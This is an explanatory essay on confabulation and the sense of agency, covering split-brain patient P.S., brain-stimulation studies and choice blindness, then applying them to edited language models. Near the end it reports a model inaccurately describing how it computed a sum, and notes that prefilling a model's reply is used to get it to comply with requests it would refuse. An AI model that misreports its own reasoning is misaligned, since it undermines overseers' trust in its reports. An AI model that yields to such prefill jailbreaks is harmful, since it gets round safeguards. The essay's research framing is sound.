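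The evidence that the two hemispheres had different ambitions is weaker than it sounds. "Drafting" was one of the words in the second test, and the two ratings were only one step apart. A boy with an intact brain who likes both cars and technical drawing might give either answer on different days. The story has also become neater over the years. In 2020, LeDoux and two co-authors reported the right hemisphere's answer as a job, "race car driver", but P.S. had spelled "automobile race".

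### The chicken, the snow and the shovel

P.S. gave his most famous explanation in a test that Gazzaniga and LeDoux described in their book *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They flashed two pictures at once, a chicken claw on the right, which went to his left hemisphere, and a snow scene on the left, which went to his right hemisphere. P.S. then had to point to cards that went with what he had seen. He chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Both choices were sensible, since a shovel goes with snow.

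The experimenter asked him why he had chosen those cards. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* reports that he answered, "Oh, that's simple," and said that the claw went with the chicken, "and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed."

P.S. could see his left hand pointing because, as Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* points out, both hemispheres could see the cards. He knew he had seen a claw and chosen a chicken and a shovel. To mention the snow, he would have needed information that had reached only his right hemisphere. If it had also reached the left, "you need a shovel for snow" would have been an easier answer than one about chicken sheds, so his mistake is evidence that it hadn't.

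Gazzaniga and LeDoux also flashed commands to the right hemisphere. When the command was "stand up", P.S. stood up, and the experimenter asked, "Why did you do that?" He replied, "Oh, I needed to stretch." A textbook from Macmillan Learning, citing a later account by Gazzaniga, describes a patient who received the command "walk" and explained, "I'm going into the house to get a Coke." Like Delgado's patient, who said he was looking for his slippers, he named a goal that would have explained the movement.

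The stretching answer is easier to judge than the shovel answer. In a matching game, "Why did you choose that card?" can mean "How does that card fit?" A shovel does fit a chicken, since people use shovels to clean chicken sheds, so P.S. may have been answering that question correctly. But "I needed to stretch" is a claim about what made him stand up. He might have been stiff and glad to stand, but he stood up when the word appeared. The Coke answer is different because it states a plan, which the patient could then carry out. If he went indoors and drank one, the reason he had invented for walking would have become his reason to keep walking.

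### What the interpreter is supposed to do

Gazzaniga explained these answers by proposing an *interpreter*, a process in the left hemisphere that makes sense of a person's own behaviour. On a page published by The Planetary Society, he writes that with this process the left brain "is always trying to explain our actions." The interpreter uses whatever information the left hemisphere has, and its explanation feels to the speaker like an ordinary reason. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* describes it as depending on inference as well as language. On this view, the interpreter gives all of us a sense of being one person, although separate brain processes start many of our actions.

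The hypothesis predicts that when the left hemisphere has no information about the cause of an act, the patient will still give a reason, build it from what he can see or already knows, and sincerely believe it. It also predicts that the right hemisphere won't produce reasons in the same way. *Creative brains*, a paper on how designers think, goes further and takes the chicken case to show that the interpreter cannot tolerate uncertainty. If that is right, a patient who doesn't know why he acted will never say that he doesn't know.

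Early on, Gazzaniga and LeDoux offered another explanation. Their chapter *On the Mechanisms of Mind* cites the psychologist Leon Festinger, whose theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel uncomfortable when events clash with their expectations and try to remove the clash. On this account, P.S. noticed that his body had done something he hadn't started, felt uneasy, and found a reason that relieved the unease.

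The dissonance account requires P.S. to notice that the action wasn't his. His replies, such as "Oh, that's simple", show no sign of shock, though he may have recovered too quickly for anyone to see. A simpler possibility is that he never felt anything odd. He would have found himself standing up, assumed he had meant to, which is almost always a safe assumption, and looked for a likely motive. Measuring his heart rate or sweating might have helped to decide between these explanations, because the dissonance account predicts a moment of stress before the answer.

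### Do patients ever say "I don't know"?

Split-brain patients sometimes admit ignorance. Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain* describes patients who saw a picture of a spoon with the right hemisphere only. They couldn't say what they had seen, but with the left hand they found a spoon by touch among hidden objects. Told that this was correct, a patient might ask, "How could I possibly pick out the correct object", since he didn't know what he had seen. Like P.S. when he pointed to the shovel, he had chosen well for a reason hidden from his left hemisphere, but he was baffled and offered no explanation.

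Gazzaniga's memoir, *Michael S. Gazzaniga*, describes something similar in patients whose brains were not split. Doctors anaesthetised each patient's left hemisphere for a few minutes, and while it was asleep, experimenters placed an object in the patient's left hand. When the left hemisphere woke up, the patients "claimed to have no idea" what they had held. Seconds later, they pointed to a matching object with the left hand.

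These cases refute the claim that the left hemisphere can't tolerate uncertainty, but they are compatible with the more modest claim that it tends to explain actions. A person asked "What did you hold?" can say he doesn't know, but that answer is harder to give to "Why did you stand up?" because people expect to know their own motives. This doesn't explain the bafflement over the spoon as easily, because that patient was puzzled by his own action. But the task had just reminded him that he couldn't identify what he had seen, whereas P.S. had seen a chicken claw and could use it in his explanation.

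We can't tell from the quotations how often patients explain and how often they give up, because these are the replies that somebody found worth repeating. Looking back in 2020, LeDoux and colleagues come nearest to giving a frequency when they write that the left hemisphere "routinely took things in stride". If P.S. gave a confident reason on, say, 45 trials out of 50, the interpreter hypothesis is well supported. If he gave one on only 10 and shrugged on the rest, we would want to know what was special about those 10.

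As with Delgado's patient, the wording of the question matters, because "Why did you do that?" assumes that P.S. had a reason. The experimenters could have asked "What just happened?" or "Did you mean to do that?" and allowed "I'm not sure" as an answer. On some trials they could also have flashed the command to his left hemisphere, so that he knew why he was standing, and compared the two sets of replies. P.S. was used to tests in which words appeared on a screen, so he could have guessed that he had been shown a command to stand, but he didn't in the replies that LeDoux and colleagues quote.

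### How far can we generalise from P.S.?

LeDoux and colleagues warned in 1977 that P.S. could show what can exist in a right hemisphere but not what normally does. No other split-brain patient then known had so much language on the right. His early seizures on the left side may partly explain this. An experimenter can send written commands only to a right hemisphere that can read them, so most patients could not have taken the test P.S. took.

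There are few split-brain patients, and surgeons now rarely cut the callosum completely. Patients also differ in which connections they lost, because surgeons sometimes also cut other bridges between the hemispheres. In a Caltech doctoral thesis, Myers (1984) acknowledges that the small sample and years of epilepsy raise doubts about how typical these brains are. Myers still defends using them as a guide to normal brains, because the Caltech patients had little other damage and had their operations after their hemispheres had taken on their usual roles. This defence doesn't fit P.S. very well, because his left hemisphere had been causing seizures since he was two.

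It is also uncertain whether only the left hemisphere produces explanations. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* argues that both hemispheres reason, but that the left reduces uncertainty by proposing explanations while the right detects and resolves inconsistencies. In 2003, the psychologist Paul Corballis had already described a "right-hemisphere interpreter" for what people see. If this division of labour is right, cutting the callosum in a patient like P.S. hides the true cause from the hemisphere that talks and also disconnects that hemisphere from the one best able to detect a poor explanation.

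P.S.'s Scrabble letters would allow a direct test of whether people also invent reasons with the right hemisphere. An experimenter could flash a picture to the left hemisphere only, let P.S. choose a card with his right hand, and then ask the right hemisphere to spell out why. If he spelled a confident wrong reason, people would seem to invent reasons with whichever hemisphere lacks the facts. If he spelled nothing, or "don't know", that would support Gazzaniga's view that the left hemisphere is special. Spelling is slow, though, so he might spell nothing only because his explanation was too long.

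### Is there one person in a split brain or two?

Calling P.S.'s reply "the left hemisphere's explanation" can suggest that a second person, in his right hemisphere, knew better. LeDoux and colleagues believed in 1977 that his right hemisphere had a consciousness of its own. They reported that he was calm on the day his two sets of ratings agreed, and aggressive and hard to manage on the day they didn't. That comparison rests on a few test sessions, and a bad mood could have caused both the poor ratings and the poor behaviour.

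Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients seem like one person. They behave normally in company and say they feel unchanged, although nobody has observed their daily lives in much detail. In 2017, the psychologist Yair Pinto and his colleagues published results that led them to doubt that these patients' consciousness is divided. De Haan and colleagues report that their patient matched pictures better when they appeared on the left, and matched pictures to words better when they appeared on the right, so his perception was divided. But he did equally well whether he answered with his left hand, his right hand or his voice. On the textbook account, his left hand should have done better with things on the left, and his voice with things on the right. Patients in several studies could also report, in words or with either hand, that a flash had appeared and where it was, anywhere in the visual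 field.

Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied in the same year that two separate hemispheres could produce the same results by cueing each other. A patient who has lived for years without a callosum may learn to pass information between them through eye or face movements too small for an observer to notice. In one earlier test, Joe saw a digit on the left and couldn't name it. He guessed aloud and pointed up or down with his left hand to show whether to go higher or lower, until he reached the right number. Gazzaniga was once nearly misled when he flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. But each hemisphere had controlled the drawing of its own item, one after the other. When the words were "sky" and "scraper", he didn't draw a tall building.

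Another possibility is that connections deep in the brain, many of which the surgeons leave intact, carry some information between the hemispheres. Each hemisphere also has some control over the upper arm on its own side, so a patient's choice of hand doesn't prove which hemisphere is answering. Joe may even have known the number all along but had trouble saying it until the guessing game helped him find the word.

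De Haan and 11 colleagues, including Pinto and Volz, agree that the evidence can't yet settle the question. They propose asking a patient to choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining something, such as an activity, while a scanner records each hemisphere separately. The hemispheres would often signal different choices if each decided independently, but not if the patient had a single decider.

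P.S.'s explanation is false whether he has two conscious subjects or one. If there are two, one of them took credit for what the other did. If there is one, he acted on information he couldn't put into words and then misreported his reason. De Haan and colleagues also mention a third possibility, that the patient remains one person but sometimes feels detached and not in control of an action, as people do in depersonalisation. P.S. doesn't seem to have felt this way, since he explained his action by saying "I needed to stretch".

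Some patients do disown what the left hand does. For a while after the operation, a patient may find one hand unbuttoning a shirt while the other is buttoning it, or putting groceries back on the shelf. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* says that patients treat the hand as an annoying misbehaving limb and don't report another person taking control. In these cases the hand interfered with something the patient already planned to do, whereas P.S. had no plan that standing up would have interfered with.

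### Reasons from people with intact brains

People with an intact corpus callosum also give false reasons for what they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a test in which 52 shoppers picked the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The stockings were identical, but the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, from left to right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

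Shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right, found no difference, and settled on the last pair, so position might not be quite the right description of the cause. A shopper who denied choosing the pair because it was on the right would then be correct in a narrow sense. But a shopper who praised the pair's better knit was wrong, since all four pairs had the same knit. This makes the stockings a better test than the paper clips in Lawson and colleagues' magnetic pulse study, because the clips weren't quite identical.

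In another test, students memorised pairs of words, some meant to bring a certain answer to mind later. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, should have been more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across tests of this kind, the word pairs doubled the rate of expected answers from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the words they had memorised. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. As with Lawson and colleagues' volunteers, we can't say which explanations were wrong, because about half of the students who gave the expected answer would presumably have given it anyway.

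Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases work out what would plausibly make someone do such a thing and sincerely report that, rather than looking inward and finding the cause. Their best evidence is that outsiders who had only heard the situation described suggested much the same causes as the people who had been in it. If the participants had been observing their own mental processes, they should have done better than the outsiders. P.S.'s explanation about the chicken shed fits this pattern, since anyone who saw the cards and the claw but not the snow could have given it.

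In 2005, the Swedish researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. In three of the 15, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the *rejected* one. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something.

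The other participants explained why they had chosen a face they had just turned down, with about as much detail, feeling and certainty as when they explained their real choices. The researchers called this effect *choice blindness*. Many of these explanations can't be proved false, because "she looks friendly" might be true of both women and might have been a reason for the original choice. But some people named a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, so it can't have been their reason for choosing the other one.

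The participants in this experiment had no brain damage and received no hidden instruction, and they had seen both faces moments earlier. The choice also mattered little to them. Someone who had picked a flat or a spouse would presumably notice a swap. In P.S.'s case we know exactly which fact was missing, but in this experiment the researchers couldn't tell whether a participant had forgotten the first face, had never looked at it closely, or had trusted the photograph in their hand.

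At the end, the researchers asked participants to imagine an experiment in which somebody secretly swapped the faces they chose. Of those who had shown no sign of noticing any swap, 84% said they would have noticed.

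## What decides between disowning and explaining?

Two of Delgado's patients moved when electrodes stimulated their brains. One, whose hand closed, blamed the doctor's electricity, while the other explained his movement by saying he was looking for his slippers. Psychologists have three main accounts of how people recognise their own actions, and each explains this difference in its own way. The brain may check each movement against a prediction, people may infer that they acted because they were thinking of the act just beforehand, or they may weigh several clues against what they already expect.

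### Checking a movement against a prediction

In *Sense of Agency*, Haggard (2026) traces an early form of the comparator to the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who wondered why the world seems to stay still when we move our eyes. The image on the retina shifts, but Helmholtz argued that the brain uses its command to the eye muscles to predict the shift, then subtracts it. If you press gently on one eye through the lid, the room seems to jump because the brain has sent no such command.

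On the comparator account, the brain does much the same for the limbs. It predicts how your arm will move, then subtracts the signals that come back from the arm. If nothing is left over, you feel that you moved your arm, but if something is, the movement seems to have come from elsewhere.

This account fits the patient whose hand closed. The current moved his fingers without a command from him, so he had no prediction for the movement to match. *Agency and Anxiety* describes ordinary involuntary movements in the same way. The person knows from signals in the limb that his own body is moving, but without a command he has no sense of having started the movement. The paper also quotes a man with schizophrenia who said, "They inserted a computer in my brain," and complained that it turned him left and right. No such device existed, but if his comparator was faulty, movements he produced himself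 could have felt imposed. Delgado's other patient did have an electrode in his brain, yet he gave a reason of his own, saying he was looking for his slippers.

The comparator can explain the man's answer about his slippers only if the current also triggered the preparation that normally comes before a movement. This is possible, because Delgado's electrode was in a bundle of fibres and the current could have spread to areas that plan movements. The man's brain would then have predicted that his head would turn, and the prediction would have matched the movement. Delgado had no recordings that could show whether this happened.

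Haggard raises two more general problems. First, when a movement goes as predicted, the subtraction leaves nothing, and it isn't clear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive feeling of control. Second, people seem to work out some of their agency afterwards. In one experiment, a key press was sometimes followed by a tone. When the tone was likely, people judged their press to be later, closer to the tone, even on trials when no tone came, so they must have been predicting it. When the tone was less likely, their judgment shifted only if the tone sounded. Prediction can't explain that shift, because the tone changed how they perceived a press that had already happened.

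Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, argue that experiments like this one study control over events in the outside world, while the comparator came from studies of the sensations of movement itself. For movement, they think a signal from the motor system could produce the sense of agency without any comparison. Both this simpler account and the comparator predict that people will disown movements caused by stimulating the motor cortex, so such cases can't decide between them.

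### Thinking of it just before

Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), ask us to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You think a certain branch is about to move, and it does. You look away, look back, think the same thing, and it moves again. You would probably start to feel that you were moving it. They argue that we are in the same position with our own arms and legs, because we think of a movement, it happens, and we infer that the thought caused it.

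They propose three conditions for this inference. The thought must come shortly before the act (priority), it must fit the act (consistency), and there must be no other apparent cause (exclusivity). You wouldn't feel that you had moved the branch if the thought came only afterwards, or if you saw a lumberjack shaking it. The thought need not be the real cause, because unconscious processes could produce both the thought and the act.

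Wegner and Wheatley tested the role of timing with 51 students. Each student sat opposite an accomplice of the experimenters who posed as a fellow student. Both put their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and moved it in slow circles, which moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 small toys. After about 30 seconds, music in the student's headphones signalled the student to stop the cursor. The student then marked a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the experimenters converted the mark to a percentage.

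On four trials, the accomplice received instructions through headphones and forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy, such as a swan. The student heard the toy's name 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. On the other trials, the accomplice let the student decide where to stop.

Students rated the forced stops as 52% intended on average. Ratings were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or one second after, and this rise and fall was statistically significant (F(1,47) = 5.00, p < 0.05). When students were free to stop where they liked, their average rating was 56%.

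Hearing the swan's name might have led students to steer towards it themselves. Wegner and Wheatley checked this in the free trials. Students stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from a toy they had just heard named, and 7.83 centimetres from it when they had heard a word for something not in the picture. The difference wasn't significant, so hearing a toy's name didn't seem to make students steer towards it.

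The experiment is good evidence that a well-timed thought can raise someone's feeling of having intended a shared movement. It doesn't show that people will claim an act that someone else performed, though it is often cited for that. The students' hands were on the board and moved with it, so they took part in every stop. They rated how much they had intended the stop, and 52% is near the middle of that scale. Nobody asked them who had made the stop. The accomplice sometimes couldn't force it, so only 27 to 40 of the 51 students provided a usable rating at each timing, and only eight did at all four. The result therefore isn't good evidence that a thought alone would make Delgado's patient claim the stimulated fist as a voluntary act.

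Another experiment that Wegner and Wheatley describe produced the reverse mistake. Students heard easy questions, such as whether Washington, DC is the capital of the United States, and pressed "yes" or "no" on behalf of a partner whose fingers lay on theirs. They believed they were sensing the partner's tiny muscle movements. The partner had heard no questions, but the students answered 87% correctly and credited the partner with 37% of the influence on the answers. They partly disowned their own answers because another person could plausibly have produced them. The epilepsy patient who blamed a sham stimulation for what was probably an ordinary urge to urinate may have made the same mistake.

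On this theory, a patient should disown a movement when he had no thought of it or when he can see that the surgeon caused it. Delgado's patient with the closed fist met both conditions. For the patient looking for his slippers, the electrode in his head was an obvious rival cause, so exclusivity predicts that he would have doubted the movement was his own, unless he didn't think of the electrode.

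P.S., the split-brain patient who stood up and said he needed to stretch, is a harder case for the theory. The half of his brain that spoke had no apparent reason to think of standing before he stood. Wegner and Wheatley list such patients among the exceptions to priority and suggest that consistency and exclusivity can make up for its absence. That may be true, but if one condition can replace another, the theory can fit almost any answer P.S. might have given.

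### Weighing the clues

Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, combine signals from inside the motor system with clues from outside it. They borrow the idea from research on perception, where people combine sight and touch by giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. If σ² is the variance of a clue, meaning how much its readings scatter, the weight of clue 1 among two clues is

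*w*₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Suppose you judge the width of a box to be 52 millimetres by eye, with a variance of 1, and 57 millimetres by touch, with a variance of 4. Sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch a weight of 0.2, so the combined estimate is 53 millimetres. If the room is dim and the variance of sight rises to 4, the weights become equal and the estimate moves to 54.5 millimetres.

Moore and Fletcher suggest that people judge whether they performed an action in a similar way, but also use a *prior*, which is how likely they thought each possible cause was before considering the clues. They cite an experiment in which words that hinted at a movement's effect influenced people's sense of agency more when the movement was involuntary, so that people had no reliable signal from their own motor system.

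Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the person acted rather than the surgeon are the odds before considering the evidence, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the person acted than if the surgeon did. The numbers below are invented to show how the answer changes.

| Situation | Prior odds, self to other | Likelihood if self | Likelihood if other | Probability of "self" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
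| The hand moves with no preparation | 1:1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The hand moves after a matching urge | 1:1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| The hand moves after a matching urge, but the patient expects stimulation | 1:9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| The body moves with no preparation, and no other cause comes to mind | 99:1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

In the first row, the electrode is in the motor cortex, where stimulated movements nearly always come without preparation. People rarely move that way on their own, so the patient has good reason to blame the surgeon. In the second row, the electrode is in an area where the current produces an urge before three movements in ten. An urge is three times as likely if the patient acted, so he puts the probability that he did it at 0.75. In the third row, the patient feels the same urge but thinks the surgeon is nine times as likely to be responsible, perhaps because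 he has just heard the machine switched on.

The last row may describe P.S. He had stood up thousands of times and, as far as he could tell, always because he meant to. If the prior odds that he meant to stand are 99 to 1, the probability is still 0.84 when he felt no preparation for the movement. His claim is then a reasonable conclusion from poor information. By the same arithmetic, a patient who learns about the hidden instruction might stop claiming the act, though nothing about the movement has changed.

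This approach is so flexible that we can make the calculation produce any answer if we choose the priors and likelihoods after seeing what a patient said. Moore and Fletcher admit that the evidence for their view is indirect and suggest changing the reliability of two clues separately, as researchers have done with sight and touch. They make one prediction that surgeons could test. Current in the parietal cortex made Desmurget's patients believe that they had moved, but they couldn't see their bodies. The belief should have been weaker if they had been able to watch their still hands.

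Moore and Fletcher also argue that those patients are a problem for the other two accounts. The patients had not moved, so they had no sensation of movement to match a prediction and no action that a thought could seem to cause. The objection to Wegner's theory is convincing, but the objection to the comparator is less convincing because the current may have disrupted the comparison too.

### When the current stops the hand

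Fornia and colleagues tested whether the comparison depends on the premotor cortex by interrupting patients' voluntary movements. The 12 patients had slow-growing tumours in the left hemisphere, at least a centimetre from the areas being tested. Each patient repeatedly turned a small cylinder with the right thumb and index finger, at their own pace and without seeing the hand.

Eight patients said "OK" each time a turn went normally and "STOP" if they had difficulty. The surgeon stimulated the premotor cortex in four of them and the hand area of the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and limb position, in the other four. Another four patients received premotor stimulation and were asked immediately afterwards whether they had done the task correctly.

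| Area stimulated | When the patient reported | Trials in which the hand stopped | Trials in which the patient reported normal movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premotor cortex | During stimulation | 9 | 8 |
| Premotor cortex | Just after | 4 | 4 |
| Somatosensory cortex | During stimulation | 10 | 0 |

In a few more premotor trials, which Fornia and colleagues excluded, the current also stopped the patient's speech. The paper reports four such trials in one place and six in another. When these patients could speak again, they too said they had been moving normally.

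Just before the stimulation began, a neuropsychologist suddenly jammed the cylinder, and every patient reported the problem. The patients could evidently feel when the movement failed and knew how to say so. But the experimenters ran no catch trials during stimulation to check that patients weren't answering from habit. For example, they could have jammed the cylinder while stimulating a harmless site. Without this check, a patient who kept saying "OK" may have noticed his hand stop but struggled to switch words.

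Two findings make this unlikely. Patients named pictures under the same stimulation, which requires a new word each time, and they didn't get stuck repeating an old one. The four patients who answered after the current was off were also wrong. However, there were only 13 premotor trials, and "yes" was the answer patients would normally give.

Fornia and colleagues conclude that the premotor cortex contains a comparator. When the current disabled it, the patients still intended to turn the cylinder but couldn't detect that they had failed. When the current reached the somatosensory cortex instead, the comparator still worked and detected that the movement was missing. The motor signal that Christensen and Grunbaum propose could explain why the premotor patients felt that they were moving, but it wouldn't by itself explain how the other patients knew they had stopped.

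Wegner's theory explains little here. The patients had a fitting thought and no other obvious cause, but the theory is about who gets credit for an act that happened. Cue weighting explains the premotor patients' answers better, because a strong intention and several seconds of successful turning would both favour "I'm still moving". But disturbing the somatosensory cortex should have made the signals from the fingers less reliable, so those patients should have relied more on their intention and also said "OK". They said "STOP" every time. A defender of cue weighting could reply that the current may have made their fingers tingle, which would have been a strong clue that something was wrong.

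Patients also notice when stimulation of the parietal cortex stops their hand. Desmurget and colleagues asked 16 patients to move a hand continuously while surgeons stimulated this area. At certain sites towards the back and top of it, the hand stopped at once and started again when the current ended, while speech and foot movements were unaffected. According to Fornia and colleagues, all these patients were fully aware that they couldn't move. Together with the results from the somatosensory patients, this makes it more likely that the premotor cortex has a special role in noticing a failed movement.

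The paralysed woman who insisted she was clapping made a similar mistake. In *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness*, Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues studied two patients like her, who denied that their left side was paralysed. When asked to lift a tray with two handles, they gripped one handle with the good hand, as if the other hand were lifting too. Two patients who knew they were paralysed put the good hand under the middle of the tray.

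The researchers also attribute the denial to a damaged comparator. They studied two other patients who could move the left arm but rarely did, and who overrated their performance too. They suggest that damage had weakened these patients' intention to move, and that someone who doesn't try to move doesn't notice that he hasn't moved. This fits the comparator account, because a comparator can't detect an error without a prediction, but with only two patients in each group the evidence is only suggestive.

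Healthy people miss errors in their own movements too. Salatino, Sarasso and colleagues (2023), in *Modulation of Motor Awareness*, had 14 volunteers draw a straight line with a hidden hand while a screen showed the line tilted to one side. The volunteers corrected for the tilt by drawing at an angle, but on average they didn't notice the tilt until it reached about 14 degrees. The comparator seems to overlook small mismatches. This could help explain why people claim a finger movement as their own when a muscle stimulator has sped it up, since it is very close to the movement they intended.

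After 15 minutes of slow magnetic pulses over the right dorsal premotor cortex, the same volunteers noticed the tilt at about 11 degrees, compared with 13 after sham stimulation. Pulses like these usually reduce activity, so if the area contains a comparator, we would expect people to get worse at noticing, as Fornia's patients did. Salatino and colleagues suggest that dampening an area sometimes improves what it does. They also stimulated a different part of the premotor cortex than Fornia's team did, on the other side of the brain. Their result supports a link between this region and noticing errors, but it doesn't show how the region contributes.

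### Comparing the cases

Each account deals with whether a person feels that an act was his own. He gives a reason for it only if someone asks and he can think of a plausible motive. The table compares the main cases on these points. A "fitting prior state" is an urge, feeling or intention that matches what the person then did or said. The fourth column records whether the person knew that someone was stimulating his brain or otherwise interfering.

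| Case | Fitting prior state? | Plausible reason available? | Knew of the interference? | What the person said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado's patient with the closed fist | No, he was trying to keep his fingers straight | No | Yes | The doctor's electricity was stronger than his will |
| Volunteers whose hand twitched after a magnetic pulse | No | No | Yes | Nobody asked who had caused it |
| Desmurget's 2009 premotor patients | No | No | Yes | They hadn't moved, though they had |
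| Desmurget's 2009 parietal patients | Yes, a desire to move | Nobody asked for one | Yes | They wanted to move, and at higher current believed they had |
| Fornia's premotor patients | Yes, an intention to turn the cylinder | Yes, the task | Yes | "OK", though the hand had stopped |
| Sydney patients who grasped objects | Yes, an urge, but against instructions | Yes, the object in front of them | Yes | The hand wanted to move |
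| Delgado's patient who searched the room | Perhaps a desire to look around | Yes, slippers or a noise | He knew of the electrodes, but perhaps not when the current was on | He was looking for his slippers |
| Fried's 16-year-old patient | Yes, amusement | Yes, whatever she could see | Yes | The surgeons were funny |
| Woman with current in the cingulum bundle | Yes, happiness | Yes, she could have picked something in the room | Yes, but not which trials were real | She was happy and couldn't help smiling |
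| P.S., with a split brain | Not in the half that spoke | Yes, stretching or a chicken shed | He didn't report seeing the command | He needed to stretch |
| Wegner and Wheatley's students | Yes, a word heard seconds before | Yes, the signal to stop | No | The forced stop was about half intended |

Knowing about the stimulation didn't reliably stop people from claiming an act or inventing a reason for it. Delgado's two patients and the girl who found the surgeons funny all had electrodes in their brains. Whether the person had a fitting prior state, such as an urge, is a better guide. People disowned the closed fist, which came with no urge, and usually claimed desires and feelings. Everyone who gave a false reason also had a plausible one available. But the woman who felt happy under stimulation could have found a reason just as easily, and she instead said it was just a feeling.

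Desmurget's premotor patients are one of three cases that don't fit any account well. They moved a hand or mouth and denied having moved at all. Moore and Fletcher explain the denial by the absence of an intention, which would leave the patients with no sense of agency. But a person whose hand twitches after a magnetic pulse has no intention either, and easily notices the twitch. The accounts predict that the patients would disown the movement, but the patients didn't know they had moved. If the current also blocked signals from the limb, that would explain the denial, though it has nothing to do with agency.

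Urges to move are also hard to explain if supplementary motor urges feel more foreign than parietal ones, as Yong suggests. Fried's 1991 patients and Desmurget's parietal patients all had a fitting urge and knew about the stimulation, so Wegner's conditions don't distinguish the two groups. The comparator doesn't either, because most of the patients hadn't moved. Cue weighting could distinguish them if one kind of urge is a more reliable sign of an intention, but we would be choosing the weights to fit the result.

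The woman in the cingulum study, who claimed the happiness but not the smile, is also hard to explain. The comparator might explain why she disowned the smile, if it came without a command, but it has no prediction to check for a mood. Wegner's theory is about actions, so it doesn't explain the happiness either. Cue weighting could explain it if people have a strong prior that any feeling they have is their own, because they have never had anyone else's. But that doesn't explain why she gave no reason for her happiness, when Fried's patient, who also laughed and felt amused, gave one every time. The difference may be due to the question, since Fried asked his patient what was so funny.

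## What do the human cases predict for an edited language model?

People usually claimed an act as their own if a fitting urge or feeling came before it, and disowned it if nothing did. An engineer can create both situations in a language model, repeat them thousands of times, and know exactly what she changed. But to apply the human results, we first have to decide which edit corresponds to which kind of human case.

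### Matching edits to patients

A prefill, in which a researcher types words into the model's turn, is the nearest thing to a forced movement. Current in the motor cortex closes the hand without the usual preparation, and a researcher who types "bread" inserts a word that the network's calculations were not leading to. But a model's ordinary output also depends on a program outside the network, which picks each word, partly by chance, using the probabilities the network assigns to the possible next words. The calculations before "bread" are the same whether that program picked the word or a person typed it, so the only clue that someone forced the word is how improbable the network had made it.

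A vector added midway through the network resembles a stimulated urge. In one way it is a cleaner intervention than an electrode, because the engineer copies the vector from the model's own activations. But in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded many of his vectors just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", so a vector for bread may be closer to a readiness to talk about bread than to a desire for it.

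Fine-tuning corresponds to a lasting change of mood or taste. Like the patient who came to love Johnny Cash, a model trained on texts praising one singer would have the preference before anyone asked about it. However, doctors can switch off a stimulator, whereas fine-tuning rewrites the weights and is more like learning. A vector added in every conversation would match the stimulator better, because engineers could remove it.

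Split-brain patients are the hardest human cases to compare with an edited language model. Surgeons had cut the fibres that would have carried the reason P.S. stood up to the speaking half of his brain. Nothing is cut in a language model, and later steps of its calculation can draw on activations from earlier ones, so the information is available. But the model has never had to put that information into words. Geiping (2026) points out in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that models don't observe their own internal states during training, and so can't report on them accurately.

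In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found ordinary addition running alongside a kind of lookup table for sums like "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, but didn't mention the lookup.

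### Five predictions

Bayes' rule, which the cue-weighting account uses for human actions, also shows what a sensible answer to "Did you mean to say that?" would be. Suppose a researcher sometimes forces a word into the model's turn, choosing it at random from a list of 1,000. If *p* is the probability that the network gave to the word, then

odds that the word is the model's own = prior odds × *p* / 0.001.

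The table applies this formula to some invented cases.

| Probability the network gave the word | Share of words the researcher forces | Probability that the word is the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | Half | 99.5% |
| 1 in 500 | Half | 67% |
| 1 in 500 | Nine in ten | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Half | 1% |

A model needn't do this calculation for its answers to follow the same pattern.

*A model should disown a word that someone forces into its output.* This is the bottom row of the table, and the human precedent is the patient whose fist closed. The prediction fails if the model disowns forced words no more often than words it produced itself. A successful prediction would be harder to interpret. Lindsey notes that users write the start of a model's reply to get it to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Developers train models to resist this, so a model may disown odd words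 out of habit. A model may also be biased towards claiming forced text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tests whether a model rates an action more favourably when it appears in the model's own earlier turn than when the researchers present it neutrally. If such a bias is strong, a model may claim a forced sentence that reads naturally, much as people claimed finger movements that a muscle stimulator had slightly sped up.

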